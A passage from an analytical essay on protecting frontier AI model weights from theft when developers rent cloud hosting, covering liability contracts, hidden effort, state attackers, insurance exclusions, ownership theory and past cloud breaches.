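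Minimum standards for both firms worked much better. When the rule required safety of 0.5 from the first firm and 1 from the finished product, safety doubled and each firm's profit rose to 0.25. Before the rule existed, both firms would have liked to promise the extra work, but neither could rely on the other to do it.

A cloud version of the rule that backfired would make the developer answerable for the security of its weights wherever it hosts them. The provider might then do less and leave the developer to make up the difference. That would be worse than in the original model, because the developer can't make up for missing guards in the provider's building. Separate minimum standards for the security layers each firm controls would avoid this.

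Other models give a milder result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that serves several competing firms. When the provider invests more in safety, the firms cut back, but never by more than the provider added. For example, if each firm wants a total of 10 and the provider supplies 4, the firm adds 6. If a rule makes the provider supply 7, the firm adds 3 and the total is still 10. The rule raises the total only if it requires more than 10. A minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products never lowers safety in this model either.

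Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model, and to its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Both papers study ordinary safety failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, rather than theft. If an attacker targets the weaker layer, moving effort from one firm to the other can make the weights easier to steal, even when total effort stays the same.

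*Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) presents a model closer to cloud hosting, in which a company protects the systems of many clients and one client's problems can spread to others. A mandatory requirement made the company work harder, but also led it to take on more clients, which increased the risk they shared. A high requirement left society worse off, and making security verifiable could increase that loss. Hui, Hui and Yue concluded that certifying such companies and encouraging audits of them may not be advisable. For frontier weights, a strict standard could similarly draw several developers to the same few approved hosts, where one flaw could expose them all.

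### What the SL5 draft asks, and of whom

The SL5 draft comes from a nonprofit task force that worked with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so version 0.1 focuses on measures that take years to prepare. The last column of the table is an inference about who would do the work if one firm owned the weights and another ran the building.

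| Area | Main requirements | Who would probably do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights stay in isolated enclaves with a hardware cap on outgoing data | Both |
| Building | Shielded rooms modeled on US facilities for classified intelligence; interlocking entry doors; no wireless devices | Provider |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting; at least two fully vetted people present in the secure area | Both |
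| Chips | Attestation, isolated memory, encrypted links and tamper protection | Chip maker, if buyers insist |
| Code | Only tested and signed code runs in the enclaves | Developer |
| Suppliers | Inspection of parts; security terms that also bind subcontractors | Whoever buys the equipment |

The cap on outgoing data is especially useful when effort is hidden because, if it works, a thief inside the enclave can't send out the weights in any reasonable time, even if both firms miss the break-in. The two firms could also test the cap together, which is much easier than watching each other's staff.

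The draft doesn't divide duties between developers and data center operators. It addresses "organizations", mostly meaning the developers that hold the models. Its closest provisions build on a general NIST rule that purchase contracts should specify who is responsible for security, and require security terms to extend to subcontractors. A developer and its provider would have to negotiate the last column of the table themselves. If the developer remained answerable for the whole system, the arrangement would resemble the one-sided rule that backfired in Laufer and colleagues' model.

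The draft also leaves checking to the industry, since an organization's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a facility complies. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. Split hosting makes the question harder because the certifier is either the developer's security chief, vouching for a building that another company runs, or the provider's site manager, vouching for their own employer.

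## What changes when the attacker is a state

Most of the contracts so far move money after a theft, so someone has to notice the theft, work out what went wrong and put a price on the damage. An intelligence service makes each of those steps harder. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard to address an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The operation can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

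### Thefts that nobody notices

A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, but a spy service gains most if the victim never finds out. *Insuring the Unseen* (Johansmeyer, 2025) says that cyber espionage can stay virtually invisible for months or years, and that the most successful cases may never come to light. A state that has copied one model also has a reason to stay quiet so that it can copy the next one.

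Let d be the fraction of thefts that somebody discovers, and suppose the provider must pay P after each discovered theft. In the earlier worked example, one unit of the provider's effort lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, so it saves the provider

0.1 × d × P

The provider stops where this equals its marginal cost, 2.5y, which gives y = 0.04dP. The efficient effort is four units.

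| Share of thefts discovered | Provider's effort if it pays 100 | Payment needed for four units |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 5,000 |

The same probability of discovery, d, also reduces every other incentive that depends on discovery, including payments to other clients and the loss of customers after bad headlines. If d is one in ten, a provider would have to promise to pay ten times the loss to make up for it, and few providers would.

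The contract under which only a careless provider pays remains more effective. If the payment is 100 and one theft in ten is discovered, this contract can still get about two units of effort from the provider, compared with 0.4 under a plain payment. But somebody must be able to check how the provider worked at the time of the theft, which may be years earlier. Penalties for failing a regular audit don't depend on discovering a theft. Shares in the developer also give a host a reason to prevent thefts that stay secret, to the extent that those thefts lower the developer's profits.

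The number of thefts discovered depends partly on how hard the two firms look for them, and each firm's detection effort, like its prevention effort, is hidden from the other. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) shows that when a company pays one security specialist both to prevent and to detect breaches, as is common, the specialist has a strong reason to neglect detection.

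Suppose a cloud provider owes 100 for any theft that outsiders uncover, and outsiders uncover one in ten. If the provider finds a theft itself and keeps quiet, it expects to pay 10, so it will report the theft only if reporting costs it less than that. The contract could charge 9 for a reported theft, but with so little at stake the provider would put in only about 0.4 units of prevention. To get both honest reports and four units of prevention, the contract would have to charge the provider about 100 for a theft it reports and at least 1,000 for one it conceals and outsiders uncover.

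Some security experts recommend hiring separate firms for prevention and detection. Cezar and colleagues found that this helps with detection but creates new conflicts of interest between the client and the firms. It also loses the benefits of combining two jobs that support each other, so it can be worse than hiring one firm for both. The researchers proposed a third contract that does better than either arrangement in several respects.

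A cloud provider normally does both jobs in its own layers. A developer could hire another company to watch the traffic leaving the data center, but that company would need the provider's cooperation and would probably know less than the provider about what normal traffic looks like.

The developer may not be eager to look for a theft either. Finding one can help it protect the next model but can't get the stolen weights back, and the news may drive customers away. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company might be hacked without the public learning of it. Its users and national security could then suffer while the company faces no consequences.

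### Which layer failed

Suppose somebody does discover the theft. The obvious rule is to charge it to whichever firm's layer let the thief in. In the worked example, half of the initial risk could come through each firm's layers:

breach probability = (0.45 − 0.1x) + (0.45 − 0.1y)

If investigators always identify the right layer, each firm bears the full 100 for its own failures and nothing for the other's. Both then put in four units, the first-best level, and no outsider has to collect anything. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the firms now observe where the thief got in as well as whether a theft occurred.

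The rule gets weaker as investigators make more mistakes. If they blame the right firm three times in four, a unit of effort saves a firm 7.5 instead of 10. Each firm then puts in three units, and the breach probability rises from 10% to 30%. If they are right only half the time, each firm puts in two units and the breach probability is 50%, the same as if the firms split every loss evenly. Undiscovered thefts weaken the rule further. If investigators are right three times in four but only one theft in ten is discovered, the provider puts in only 0.3 units.

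A state attacker can make it very difficult for investigators to assign blame. It may delete logs or plant evidence that points to the wrong firm. The theft may also depend on mistakes by both firms, as when the attacker logs in with a developer's stolen password and then uses a flaw in the provider's virtualization software. Either firm could have stopped that theft, so investigators can't blame a single layer. Each firm also holds most of the records about its own layers and has a reason to interpret them in its own favor.

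The contracts Hui and colleagues designed partly avoid this problem because they depend on whether a firm worked carefully enough, whichever layer failed. An old patching record may show whether it did, even when nobody can reconstruct the attack. Hui and colleagues warned that verifying effort after a breach could still be costly, despite better tools for logging and auditing. If the thief used a flaw known only to its own agency, the break-in is very little evidence of carelessness.

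### What insurance leaves uncovered

A small provider's promise to pay could carry more weight if an insurer backed it. An insurer that covered both firms would also have a reason to inspect both and wouldn't need to decide which to blame.

Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its underwriters that, starting in March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed attacks. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a Lloyd's bulletin, sorts these exclusions into types. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. Other permitted types exclude attacks that are part of a war but, outside war, exclude only losses from attacks that significantly impair a state.

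A quiet theft of weights would not disrupt power or hospitals, so it might not trigger the narrower exclusions. Insurers may also struggle to show that a state was responsible. The law firm Mallesons writes in *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* that the insurer bears the burden of proof if no government has named the attacker.

A developer with one of the narrower policies would still probably recover little, because ordinary cyber insurance pays mainly for system restoration, legal expenses and business interruption. To recover the value of stolen secrets, the developer would have to prove and price the damage to an intangible asset. Johansmeyer found that economic cyber espionage is largely uninsured for this reason, although insurers could in principle cover it. The size of the loss is also an obstacle, because the theft of a leading model could plausibly cost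 its developer more than the $16.3 billion forecast for all cyber insurance premiums in 2025.

Insurers have recently begun to cover state-backed attacks again (*Cyber war cover makes a comeback*, Intelligent Insurer, August 2026). One new Lloyd's-approved policy covers them explicitly, which should reduce disputes over who was behind an attack. But the policy is for US operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, and it caps both the payout to each client and the total payout (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*).

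The US government's terrorism insurance program wouldn't cover the loss either, because it applies to a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism. Certification requires the attack to be violent or coercive, and secretly copying a file is neither. In March 2026 the Treasury asked for public comment on whether the program should handle cyber losses better.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurers can do the most to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that aren't product failures, because customers and markets do little to punish them. Stolen weights seem to fit that description. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants a legal mandate to encourage the major AI developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically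 exclude. Trout doesn't expect one to form without government intervention. To help with split hosting, the insurer would also have to inspect the hosts.

### Losses that fall on everyone else

Even a perfect contract between the two firms would cover only their own losses. Suppose a theft costs the developer and the provider a combined 100 and everyone else 900. A single owner of the model and the data center would receive 10% of the social benefit of its security work. Two firms that split the private loss evenly would each receive 5%.

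The straight-line formula works only when the public's loss is small, so this example uses one with diminishing returns:

breach probability = 1 ÷ (1 + total effort)

Let each unit of effort cost 1, whichever firm supplies it. A decision-maker who bears a loss of L then adds effort until the breach probability falls to 1/√L. When two firms split a loss of 100 evenly, each has only 50 at stake, so neither adds effort once the breach probability has fallen to 1/√50, or about 0.14.

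| Who decides | Loss they take into account | Breach probability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, half the private loss each | 50 each | 14.1% | 147.5 |
| One owner | 100 | 10% | 109 |
| Someone who counts everyone's loss | 1,000 | 3.2% | 62.2 |

Putting both jobs under one owner would save society 38.5, and getting that owner to count everyone's loss would save another 46.8. Ignoring the public's loss therefore does more harm here than splitting the work. With these formulas, this holds whenever the total loss is more than about six and a half times the private loss. If the public lost only 50, splitting the work would be by far the bigger problem.

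Nobody has measured the ratio of the public's loss to the developer's when a state steals a model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a very large public loss: if China stole a model that could automate research, its energy supply and willingness to build could shift the global balance of technological power. A state without enough chips to use a stolen model would do the public less harm, but the developer would still have to find out what was missing and change its plans. Johansmeyer calls such thieves "incompetent" and argues that they still do their victims real harm.

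Secrecy probably makes the firms' losses even smaller relative to the state's gain. If nobody notices the theft, the AI developer and the cloud provider keep their customers and reputations, while the state can use the model just as well.

### When a little more security buys nothing

In the formula above, every extra unit of effort helps a little, and the first units help most. The first units may instead help least against an attacker with a thousand people and several years to look for another way in.

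Suppose a state can try ten independent ways to steal the weights, and each works half the time. At least one will succeed 99.9% of the time. If the defenders close five of them, the theft still succeeds 96.9% of the time. Closing eight lowers this to 75%, and closing nine lowers it to 50%. The weights are safe only when all ten are closed. The first five closures together reduce the risk by three percentage points, while the last one reduces it by 50.

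A firm that bears a tenth of society's loss may therefore do much less than a tenth of the work. If each of ten routes costs 15 to close, closing them all costs 150. That is well worth it to a society that stands to lose 1,000, but an owner who stands to lose 100 wouldn't close any.

If each route costs only 5 to close, a single owner would close all ten. If two firms control five routes each and share the loss equally, each would close its own only if it expected the other to do the same, so both could do nothing, as in the hardening example.

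Firms may be unable to close some of the routes alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help. According to AI Frontiers, the measures needed for SL5 would also be too expensive for any single company.

Partial security still has some value. It stops weaker attackers, and it may force a state to use up tools that it would rather save for another target. It can also raise the average cost of stealing a model. If a $1 billion operation succeeds half the time, each stolen model costs the state $2 billion on average, and if the success rate falls far enough, it would be cheaper for the state to train its own. But US export controls restrict the chips it would need, so a state might keep trying to steal models even then.

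### Reasons for optimism

Developers also have strong private reasons to protect their best models. AI Frontiers points out that a company has every reason to guard an AI system that can speed up research if no other company has one. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from the developer's own automated research instead of sales to customers. A theft would then cost the developer more. If the private loss in the diminishing-returns example rose from 100 to 400 while the total stayed at 1,000, the breach probability would fall to 5% under a single owner and about 7% under two firms, closing most of the gap.

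But the public's loss would probably rise too, since a model that can automate research is also more useful to a rival state. The host's incentive would grow only if it bore some of the extra loss. Security also slows developers down, which matters in a close race. Brundage, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. A measure that halved a developer's research speed would be untenable, however much it improved security.

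Brundage nevertheless argued against "security doomers", who think that protecting AI systems from sophisticated states is either impossible or not worth the delay. The argument depends on giving up on keeping most algorithmic ideas secret, since researchers can carry them out in their heads, and concentrating on the weights of the most capable models. Weights are huge, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, not even most of the developer's own researchers. A data center could let questions and answers through while strictly limiting everything else.

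The attacker's patience affects how strict the limit has to be. If the weights take up two terabytes, a hidden leak of 10 gigabytes a day would copy out the whole model in 200 days, and a state with years to spend might accept that wait. At one gigabyte a day the theft would take about five and a half years, and by then the model would probably be badly out of date.

Brundage gives two examples to show that good security is possible. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and the private keys on which secure internet connections depend are routinely protected by their owners, even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The comparison with keys is imperfect because a popular model has to run on thousands of machines all day, while a small key can stay in a vault most of the time.

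Brundage was also optimistic about what companies could do together. Brundage expected that companies left to themselves would spend too little to stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems that would exist very soon. Brundage wanted governments to help pay for research on confidential computing, and companies to publish what they learn so that others wouldn't have to solve the same problems alone. This would lower the cost of security work for both developers and hosts, whoever bears the loss from a theft. But Brundage wrote about AI companies stopping weights from leaving "their datacenters". A developer that rents would need its host to install the limits on outgoing data and keep them working.

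## Whether a single owner would defend the weights better

In the worked example, a single decision-maker who controlled both layers and bore the whole loss cut the chance of a theft from 50% to 10%. No real company behaves quite like that, because its divisions and employees can hide their work from it. It may also be worse than a cloud provider at running data centers. Much also depends on how the company came to own both the weights and the data center.

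### Three routes to a single owner

A developer can build its own data centers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of custom-built sites in Texas, New York and elsewhere. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first major build-out it had taken on directly, rather than through partners such as Amazon and Google. But Anthropic is developing the sites with UK-based Fluidstack, and expected them to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. Some of those workers could plant a device or copy a door pass, whoever employs them. And if an outside partner runs a site day to day, as under Anthropic Direct, hosting is still split. A single-tenant building does at least keep out intruders who would have come in through another tenant.

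A cloud company can also train its own models, as Google does with Gemini. Such a company already has experienced data center staff, and it bears the whole private loss if somebody copies its model. Google also designs its own chips, so it depends less on Nvidia. However, its cloud customers may share some of the infrastructure, and any of them could let an intruder in.

Finally, a cloud provider and a developer could merge. The merged firm would have the provider's skills and the developer's reasons to be careful, but two organizations that used to bargain with each other would have to work together inside one company.

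In all three cases, one firm bears the whole joint private loss, so no contract has to divide it and no investigator has to work out which company's layer failed before anyone pays. Common ownership does nothing about the harm to the public, which can matter more than how the loss is split between the firms. The owner still depends on chip makers, builders and repair contractors, whose work it can't fully observe either.

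Owning one data center does little to protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's cloud commitments could sharply reduce its profit margins if customer demand slows, so the company has a strong reason to keep using the machines it rents. In the earlier example of four rented hosts, adding an equally secure site owned by the developer would lower the chance that every copy stays safe from 81% to 77%. A developer gets the full security benefit of self-hosting only for models it keeps off other companies' machines.

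### Hidden effort inside one company

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assumed that buying a company doesn't by itself let the buyer observe anything new. A company can audit a subsidiary, but it could have audited a separate supplier in the same way. A data center manager who skips a patch can hide it from head office about as easily as from a customer.

Grossman and Hart allowed one exception, for cases where the right to audit comes only with ownership, and it may matter a lot for clouds. A developer that owned the building could send in its own testers whenever it liked, which a cloud customer usually can't do. A sufficiently important customer might negotiate the same right into its contract.

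Ownership also changes how a firm should pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker divides their attention among tasks and will do some work without a bonus. A bonus for the measurable task draws attention away from the others. If an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

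A data center owner can't count the thefts that security work prevented, though it can easily count the machines installed and the hours they run. If it pays engineers a bonus for uptime, they have a reason to put off the restart that a security patch requires. A single owner can instead pay them a salary and tell them to take the machines down for the patch.

A separate provider earns money by supplying computing capacity and owes credits for outages, but under standard terms it pays almost nothing for stolen weights. It therefore has strong incentives to supply capacity while looking after an asset that belongs to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that such a provider will neglect the asset. They didn't write about cloud computing, but this is probably the best theoretical argument for a single owner, and it doesn't require the owner to be any better at monitoring people.

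The evidence comes from other industries. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Among electronics companies, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results. That fits the idea that firms keep hard-to-measure work in-house, although selling components is very different from guarding weights.

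Salaries give workers little reason to work harder than they would anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers make up for this in how they design jobs, by limiting what else a worker is allowed to do and by putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A data center might pay its operations team bonuses for uptime and keep its security team on salary with no uptime duties.

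Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, assumed that nobody works without incentive pay and reached a different conclusion, that sharing responsibility can be better. For example, one engineer could handle patching in two data halls while another handled access controls in both, and the firm would reward each for the results in both halls. This gives managers more ways to fine-tune the rewards, but it also makes each engineer's pay depend more on luck. Thefts are so rare that a year's results in two halls would be almost all luck, so the firm would need a better measure, such as how well the halls withstand staged break-ins.

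How much hidden effort hurts a large firm also depends on what its managers can see. Rauh found that when an employer can observe each worker's output, it can use weak incentives and fire anyone whose part fails. Hidden effort limits the firm's size only when the employer sees just the final product. A single owner may be in that position if a state attacker deletes the logs, because it may know only that the weights were stolen.

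### Who decides when the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the right to decide everything that a contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of books and then wants more. If the contract doesn't mention extra copies, whoever owns the press decides whether to print them.

Cloud contracts have similar gaps. For example, someone might discover a serious flaw in a management tool that the contract doesn't cover. The owner of the machines, either the provider or the developer, would then decide whether to shut them down that night.

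This right also affects work that people do long before the emergency. In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers each make investments that no contract can specify, then bargain over how to use the assets. A manager who expects a weak bargaining position invests less. When one firm buys the other, the buyer tends to invest too much and the acquired manager too little. Separate firms tend to invest moderately, though both may do less than they should.

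As a simplified example, suppose the developer and the data center's manager could each devise a security improvement worth 20 that works only at this site.

- **Separate firms.** Each improvement needs both firms' consent, so they share its value and whoever devised it gets 10. If devising one costs 6, both firms do it. If it costs 12, neither does.
- **The developer owns the site.** The developer keeps the full 20 from its own improvement, so it goes ahead at either cost. But it can order the manager to hand over the other improvement for nothing, so the manager doesn't bother.

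Separate ownership is therefore better when the cost is 6, and a single owner is better when it is 12. Real employers can promote or reward inventive managers, which should reduce the problem, though they cannot easily promise a reward for something nobody can describe in advance.

Grossman and Hart concluded that one firm should control both firms when its own investments matter much more than the other's, and that the firms should usually stay separate when both firms' investments matter. Securing weights requires important work from both the developer and the cloud company. If a developer bought a data center company, the managers in charge of buildings, hardware and firmware, where a state attacker is hardest to stop, would have less reason to invest. If the cloud company bought the developer, the people who look after the developer's code and keys would have weaker incentives.

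A buyer may also fail to get what it paid for. Grossman and Hart point out that a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer may get no better service than before, because the firm's value lies in the lawyer. A developer that bought a small data center company for its firmware specialists would have a similar problem if they left.

### When the provider is better at the work

Amazon, Google and Microsoft were running large data centers before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so a developer that takes over the job may do it worse. Effort x again costs kx²/2, where a smaller k means cheaper security work. The developer's k is still 2.5 for its own layer but 5 for infrastructure, where the provider's k is 1. A theft still costs the firms 100, and each unit of effort still prevents 10 of expected loss.

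A developer that hosts its own weights adds effort to each layer until one more unit would cost 10. It puts four units into its own layer and two into infrastructure, which leaves a breach probability of 30%.

If the developer rents instead, let t be the provider's share of the loss. The developer supplies 4(1 − t) units and the provider 10t, so

breach probability = 0.5 − 0.6t

This equals 30% when t is one third.

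| Arrangement | Developer's own layer | Infrastructure | Breach probability | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | 4 | 2 | 30% | 60 |
| Renting, provider bears none | 4 | 0 | 50% | 70 |
| Renting, provider bears 15% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 41% | 56.6 |
| Renting, provider bears one third | 2.7 | 3.3 | 30% | 44.4 |
| Renting, provider bears half | 2 | 5 | 20% | 37.5 |

Renting lowers the firms' total cost once the provider share exceeds about 11%, but it lowers the breach probability only above about 33%. Between those two shares, the firms save money by renting even though the weights are less safe than if the developer hosted them itself. A developer and a provider acting in their own interests would choose to rent, and the public would bear the extra risk.

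If the provider's 15% comes from owning shares in the developer, the developer has no reason to cut its own effort, and the breach probability is 35% instead of 41%. The provider would have to own 20% to match self-hosting, which is more than the current caps on Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic, though the damage a breach would do to their reputations might make up the difference.

A merged firm would have the provider's low costs and bear the whole loss. It would supply nine units at a total cost of 28.9, and the breach probability would be zero under the linear formula. No real system is that safe, but a merger that kept both firms' skills would do better than every case in the table.

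These figures treat each firm as one person. Suppose every team in both firms does half of what its owner wants. The breach probability under self-hosting rises to 60%, but the provider's break-even share of the loss is still one third. Shirking that owners can't see changes the comparison only if it is worse in one firm than in the other. If only the developer's infrastructure team slacks off by half, the breach probability under self-hosting is 40%, and a provider has to bear only a sixth of the loss to match it.

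### What banks gain from sharing a cloud

A provider can have lower costs without having better engineers. Ciet and Verdier (2022), in *Cyber Security and Cloud Outsourcing of Payments*, modeled two competing banks that can each run their own payment system or move to a shared cloud, with the same kx²/2 cost of security work. In the simplest version, the provider does all the security work and moving to the cloud doesn't make an incident more damaging. The ideal level of security is higher in the cloud as long as the provider's k is less than twice a bank's, because the banks no longer pay for the same work twice.

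The advantage shrinks if the banks still do some of the security work. If half of the system's security depends on each bank's own work, Ciet and Verdier's formula requires the provider's k to be less than two thirds of a bank's. An AI developer always does some of the security work, since no host can look after the developer's code and staff.

The same reasoning could explain the provider's k of 1. A provider with the developer's k of 5 that protects five developers at once with the same work has the same cost per developer as if k were 1. But its effort depends on every client's contract, as with the two developers that shared a host earlier. It supplies five units if it bears half of all five losses, but only one if it bears half of one developer's loss and none of the other four.

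A provider with its own model has another reason to do the shared work. Suppose the provider bears none of the developer's loss but would lose 30 if someone stole its own model, which sits behind the same infrastructure. It would then supply three units of effort. With the developer's four units, the breach probability for the developer's weights would be 20%, which is lower than under self-hosting. Anthropic may benefit from Google's interest in protecting Gemini, at least where Claude and Gemini depend on the same defenses.

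Ciet and Verdier were describing ideal levels of security, which the firms in their model often fail to reach. Banks spend too little, partly because having safer systems than their rivals would intensify competition for depositors. The provider may also hide incidents, which costs it something but makes it less likely that the banks and their depositors can claim compensation. A provider that would owe more compensation therefore hides more.

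Greater liability can even lead the provider to invest less in security. When an incident stays hidden, the banks avoid compensating their depositors, and the provider can capture some of that saving by charging the banks higher fees. It then has less reason to prevent the incident. But if all depositors consider security when they choose a bank, making the provider liable always increases its investment.

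Concealment can reverse the result of the hosting example. Suppose the provider has agreed to pay half the loss after a theft, and the developer suffers the loss whether or not it finds out. If the developer learns of fewer than two thirds of thefts, the provider pays less than a third of the loss on average, and self-hosting becomes safer. If the developer learns of only one theft in ten, the probability of a breach under renting is 47%.

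Ciet and Verdier assumed that a bank running its own system always learns about its incidents. This assumption favors self-hosting, because a site manager may hide a break-in from head office for much the same reasons that a provider hides one from a client. They also did not consider a bank buying the provider, so their results apply to the choice between renting and self-hosting but not to a merger.

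### Where each structure wins

The hosting example also assumes that the two layers' efforts add up. A single owner has a larger advantage when breaking either layer is enough to cause a breach. In the earlier two-layer example, each layer has a 50% chance of holding, and upgrading it to 90% costs a specialist 12. If the provider bears none of the loss, only the developer upgrades, and the breach probability is 55%. A developer that owned both layers would upgrade both, lowering the breach probability to 19%, even if the infrastructure upgrade cost it up to 36, three times what a specialist would pay.

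Separate firms may be safer than a single owner when a thief must break both layers. A developer that bears the whole loss would buy the one worthwhile upgrade whether or not it owned the infrastructure, leaving a breach probability of 5%. But if the provider holds only encrypted files and the developer holds the keys, no single employee can reach both, whereas someone working for a single owner might. If there is a 4% chance that one insider can open both layers, the breach probability rises to almost 9%. A single owner can reduce this risk by keeping the teams strictly apart, though this gives up some of the convenience of owning both layers.

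A developer can also keep some models on its own hardware and rent cloud capacity for the rest. In another paper called *Outsourcing Information Security*, Feng and colleagues (2018) modeled a company choosing whether to hire a security specialist that is cheaper than its own staff but might leak information. In their model, the company should do everything itself if the risk of leaks is high and outsource everything if it is low. If the risk is in between, it should outsource only the protection of its less important business, and at no level of risk is it best to outsource only the protection of its core business.

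Splitting the work weakens security in this model, because each team protects less value and so does less than it would if it protected everything. The effect may be small for a frontier developer, since most of the value is probably in its newest AI model. The developer could keep that model on its own machines while using it for research, and rent machines for the models it sells. Once it put the new model on sale, though, it would probably need rented capacity for that one too.

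| Structure | Wins when | Most likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from a cloud | The provider is much better at the work, bears a large enough share of the loss, and reports incidents | Thefts stay hidden, or the provider neglects security to deliver more capacity |
| Developer builds and runs its own site | Breaking either layer is enough, and the developer can hire good infrastructure staff | Contractors do most of the work, or copies of the same model sit on other clouds |
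| Cloud firm trains its own model | The firm's skills carry over, and its model has its own protected area | An intruder gets in through another customer |
| Merger | One side's investments matter much more than the other's, or both sides keep their key people | The acquired managers stop investing, or one insider can reach both layers |

The case for a single owner is stronger when the attackers are states. They can look for the easier layer to attack, and undetected thefts weaken a cloud provider's incentives much more than they weaken the incentives of the firm that owns the weights. But states can also exploit the mistakes of a developer that runs its own data centers badly. Under these models, a developer with a mediocre infrastructure team should probably rent from a large cloud provider that bears part of the loss from a theft, until the developer can hire a better team.

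## What breaches and measurements show

The comparison of owners and renters uses models with made-up numbers. Thefts of AI weights are too rare, or too well hidden, to test those models directly. But companies have shared security work with their hosts for decades, and researchers and investigators have recorded some of the failures.

### Separating the host's work from the customer's

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, tried to measure how much hosting companies and their customers each contribute to security. They studied shared hosting, a cheap arrangement in which many websites sit on one server. The host administers the server, but each site's owner also makes security decisions, and a criminal can exploit mistakes by either.

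The researchers couldn't observe effort directly, since hosts don't publish their security budgets or staffing. Instead they looked for outward signs of it:

1. They drew a random sample of sites from each host, which gave them 442,684 sites at 1,259 hosts in 82 countries. A program visited the sites and recorded 15 signs of care, such as up-to-date server software and protected login cookies.
2. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measurements that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the 15 signs to four factors.
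3. They calculated how much of the variation in each factor they could explain just by knowing which host a site used.
4. They compared the factors with the number of each host's sites that turned up on lists of phishing and malware sites in the second half of 2016, after adjusting for the host's size.

| Factor | Variation explained by the choice of host | Phishing at the worst tenth of hosts, compared with the best tenth |
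|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as web servers and encryption | 27% | No clear difference |
| Applications, such as site-building software and control panels | 20% | More than 4 times as much |
| Content rules that browsers enforce | 8% | Up to 1.5 times as much |
| Site owners' measures, such as protected cookies | 7% | More than twice as much |

The host made a substantial difference even to site-building software, which customers can often update themselves. Some hosts may run it for their customers or have found ways to get them to update it. Site owners' measures also mattered, and for malware they had a much stronger link with safety than the application factor did.

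This supports the premise of double moral hazard, that the result depends on both parties' work, but it is much weaker evidence that both do too little. One finding does look like neglect by hosts. Of the web servers whose version the researchers could determine, 87% were out of date, compared with 35% of site-building software. Hosts usually maintain the web servers, and few customers would know how to check them. But the researchers suggested a simpler explanation, that criminals attack site-building software more aggressively and hosts leave old setups alone until something forces them to act.

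Most of the differences between hosts had little to do with effort. Size explained 71% of the variation in phishing. The four factors explained 19% of the remaining variation in phishing and 10% in malware. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a host may start patching after an attack. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues note that Vasek and Moore found fully patched sites more likely to be broken into than unpatched ones. One Dutch host installed its own security fixes without changing the version number, so it wrongly appeared to be neglecting security.

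The study also can't show how the two parties' defenses combine. Its formula multiplies the effects of the factors, as if a thief had to get past both parties. The formula automatically implies that one party's care prevents fewer attacks when the other is careful too. If security actually depended on the less careful party, as in a weakest-link model, this formula would not show it.

The criminals in these data could also move on to millions of other cheap sites if one proved difficult. A state that wants a particular model can't do that, so it has more reason to search for the layer that is easier to attack. The researchers suggested applying their method to cloud providers and tenants, but it needs hundreds of hosts with many customers each, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

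### Four breaches in the cloud

Individual breaches show more clearly which layer failed and who paid for it.

| Breach | Who ran the layer that failed | Who bore the known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One on AWS, 2019 | Capital One, though critics also blamed a missing AWS safeguard | Capital One, which paid $270 million in a fine and a settlement |
| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Mostly the customers | At least one customer, in a settlement |
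| Theft of a Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Microsoft | Mainly Microsoft's customers |
| Russian intrusion into Microsoft, disclosed in 2024 | Microsoft | Microsoft, at least at first |

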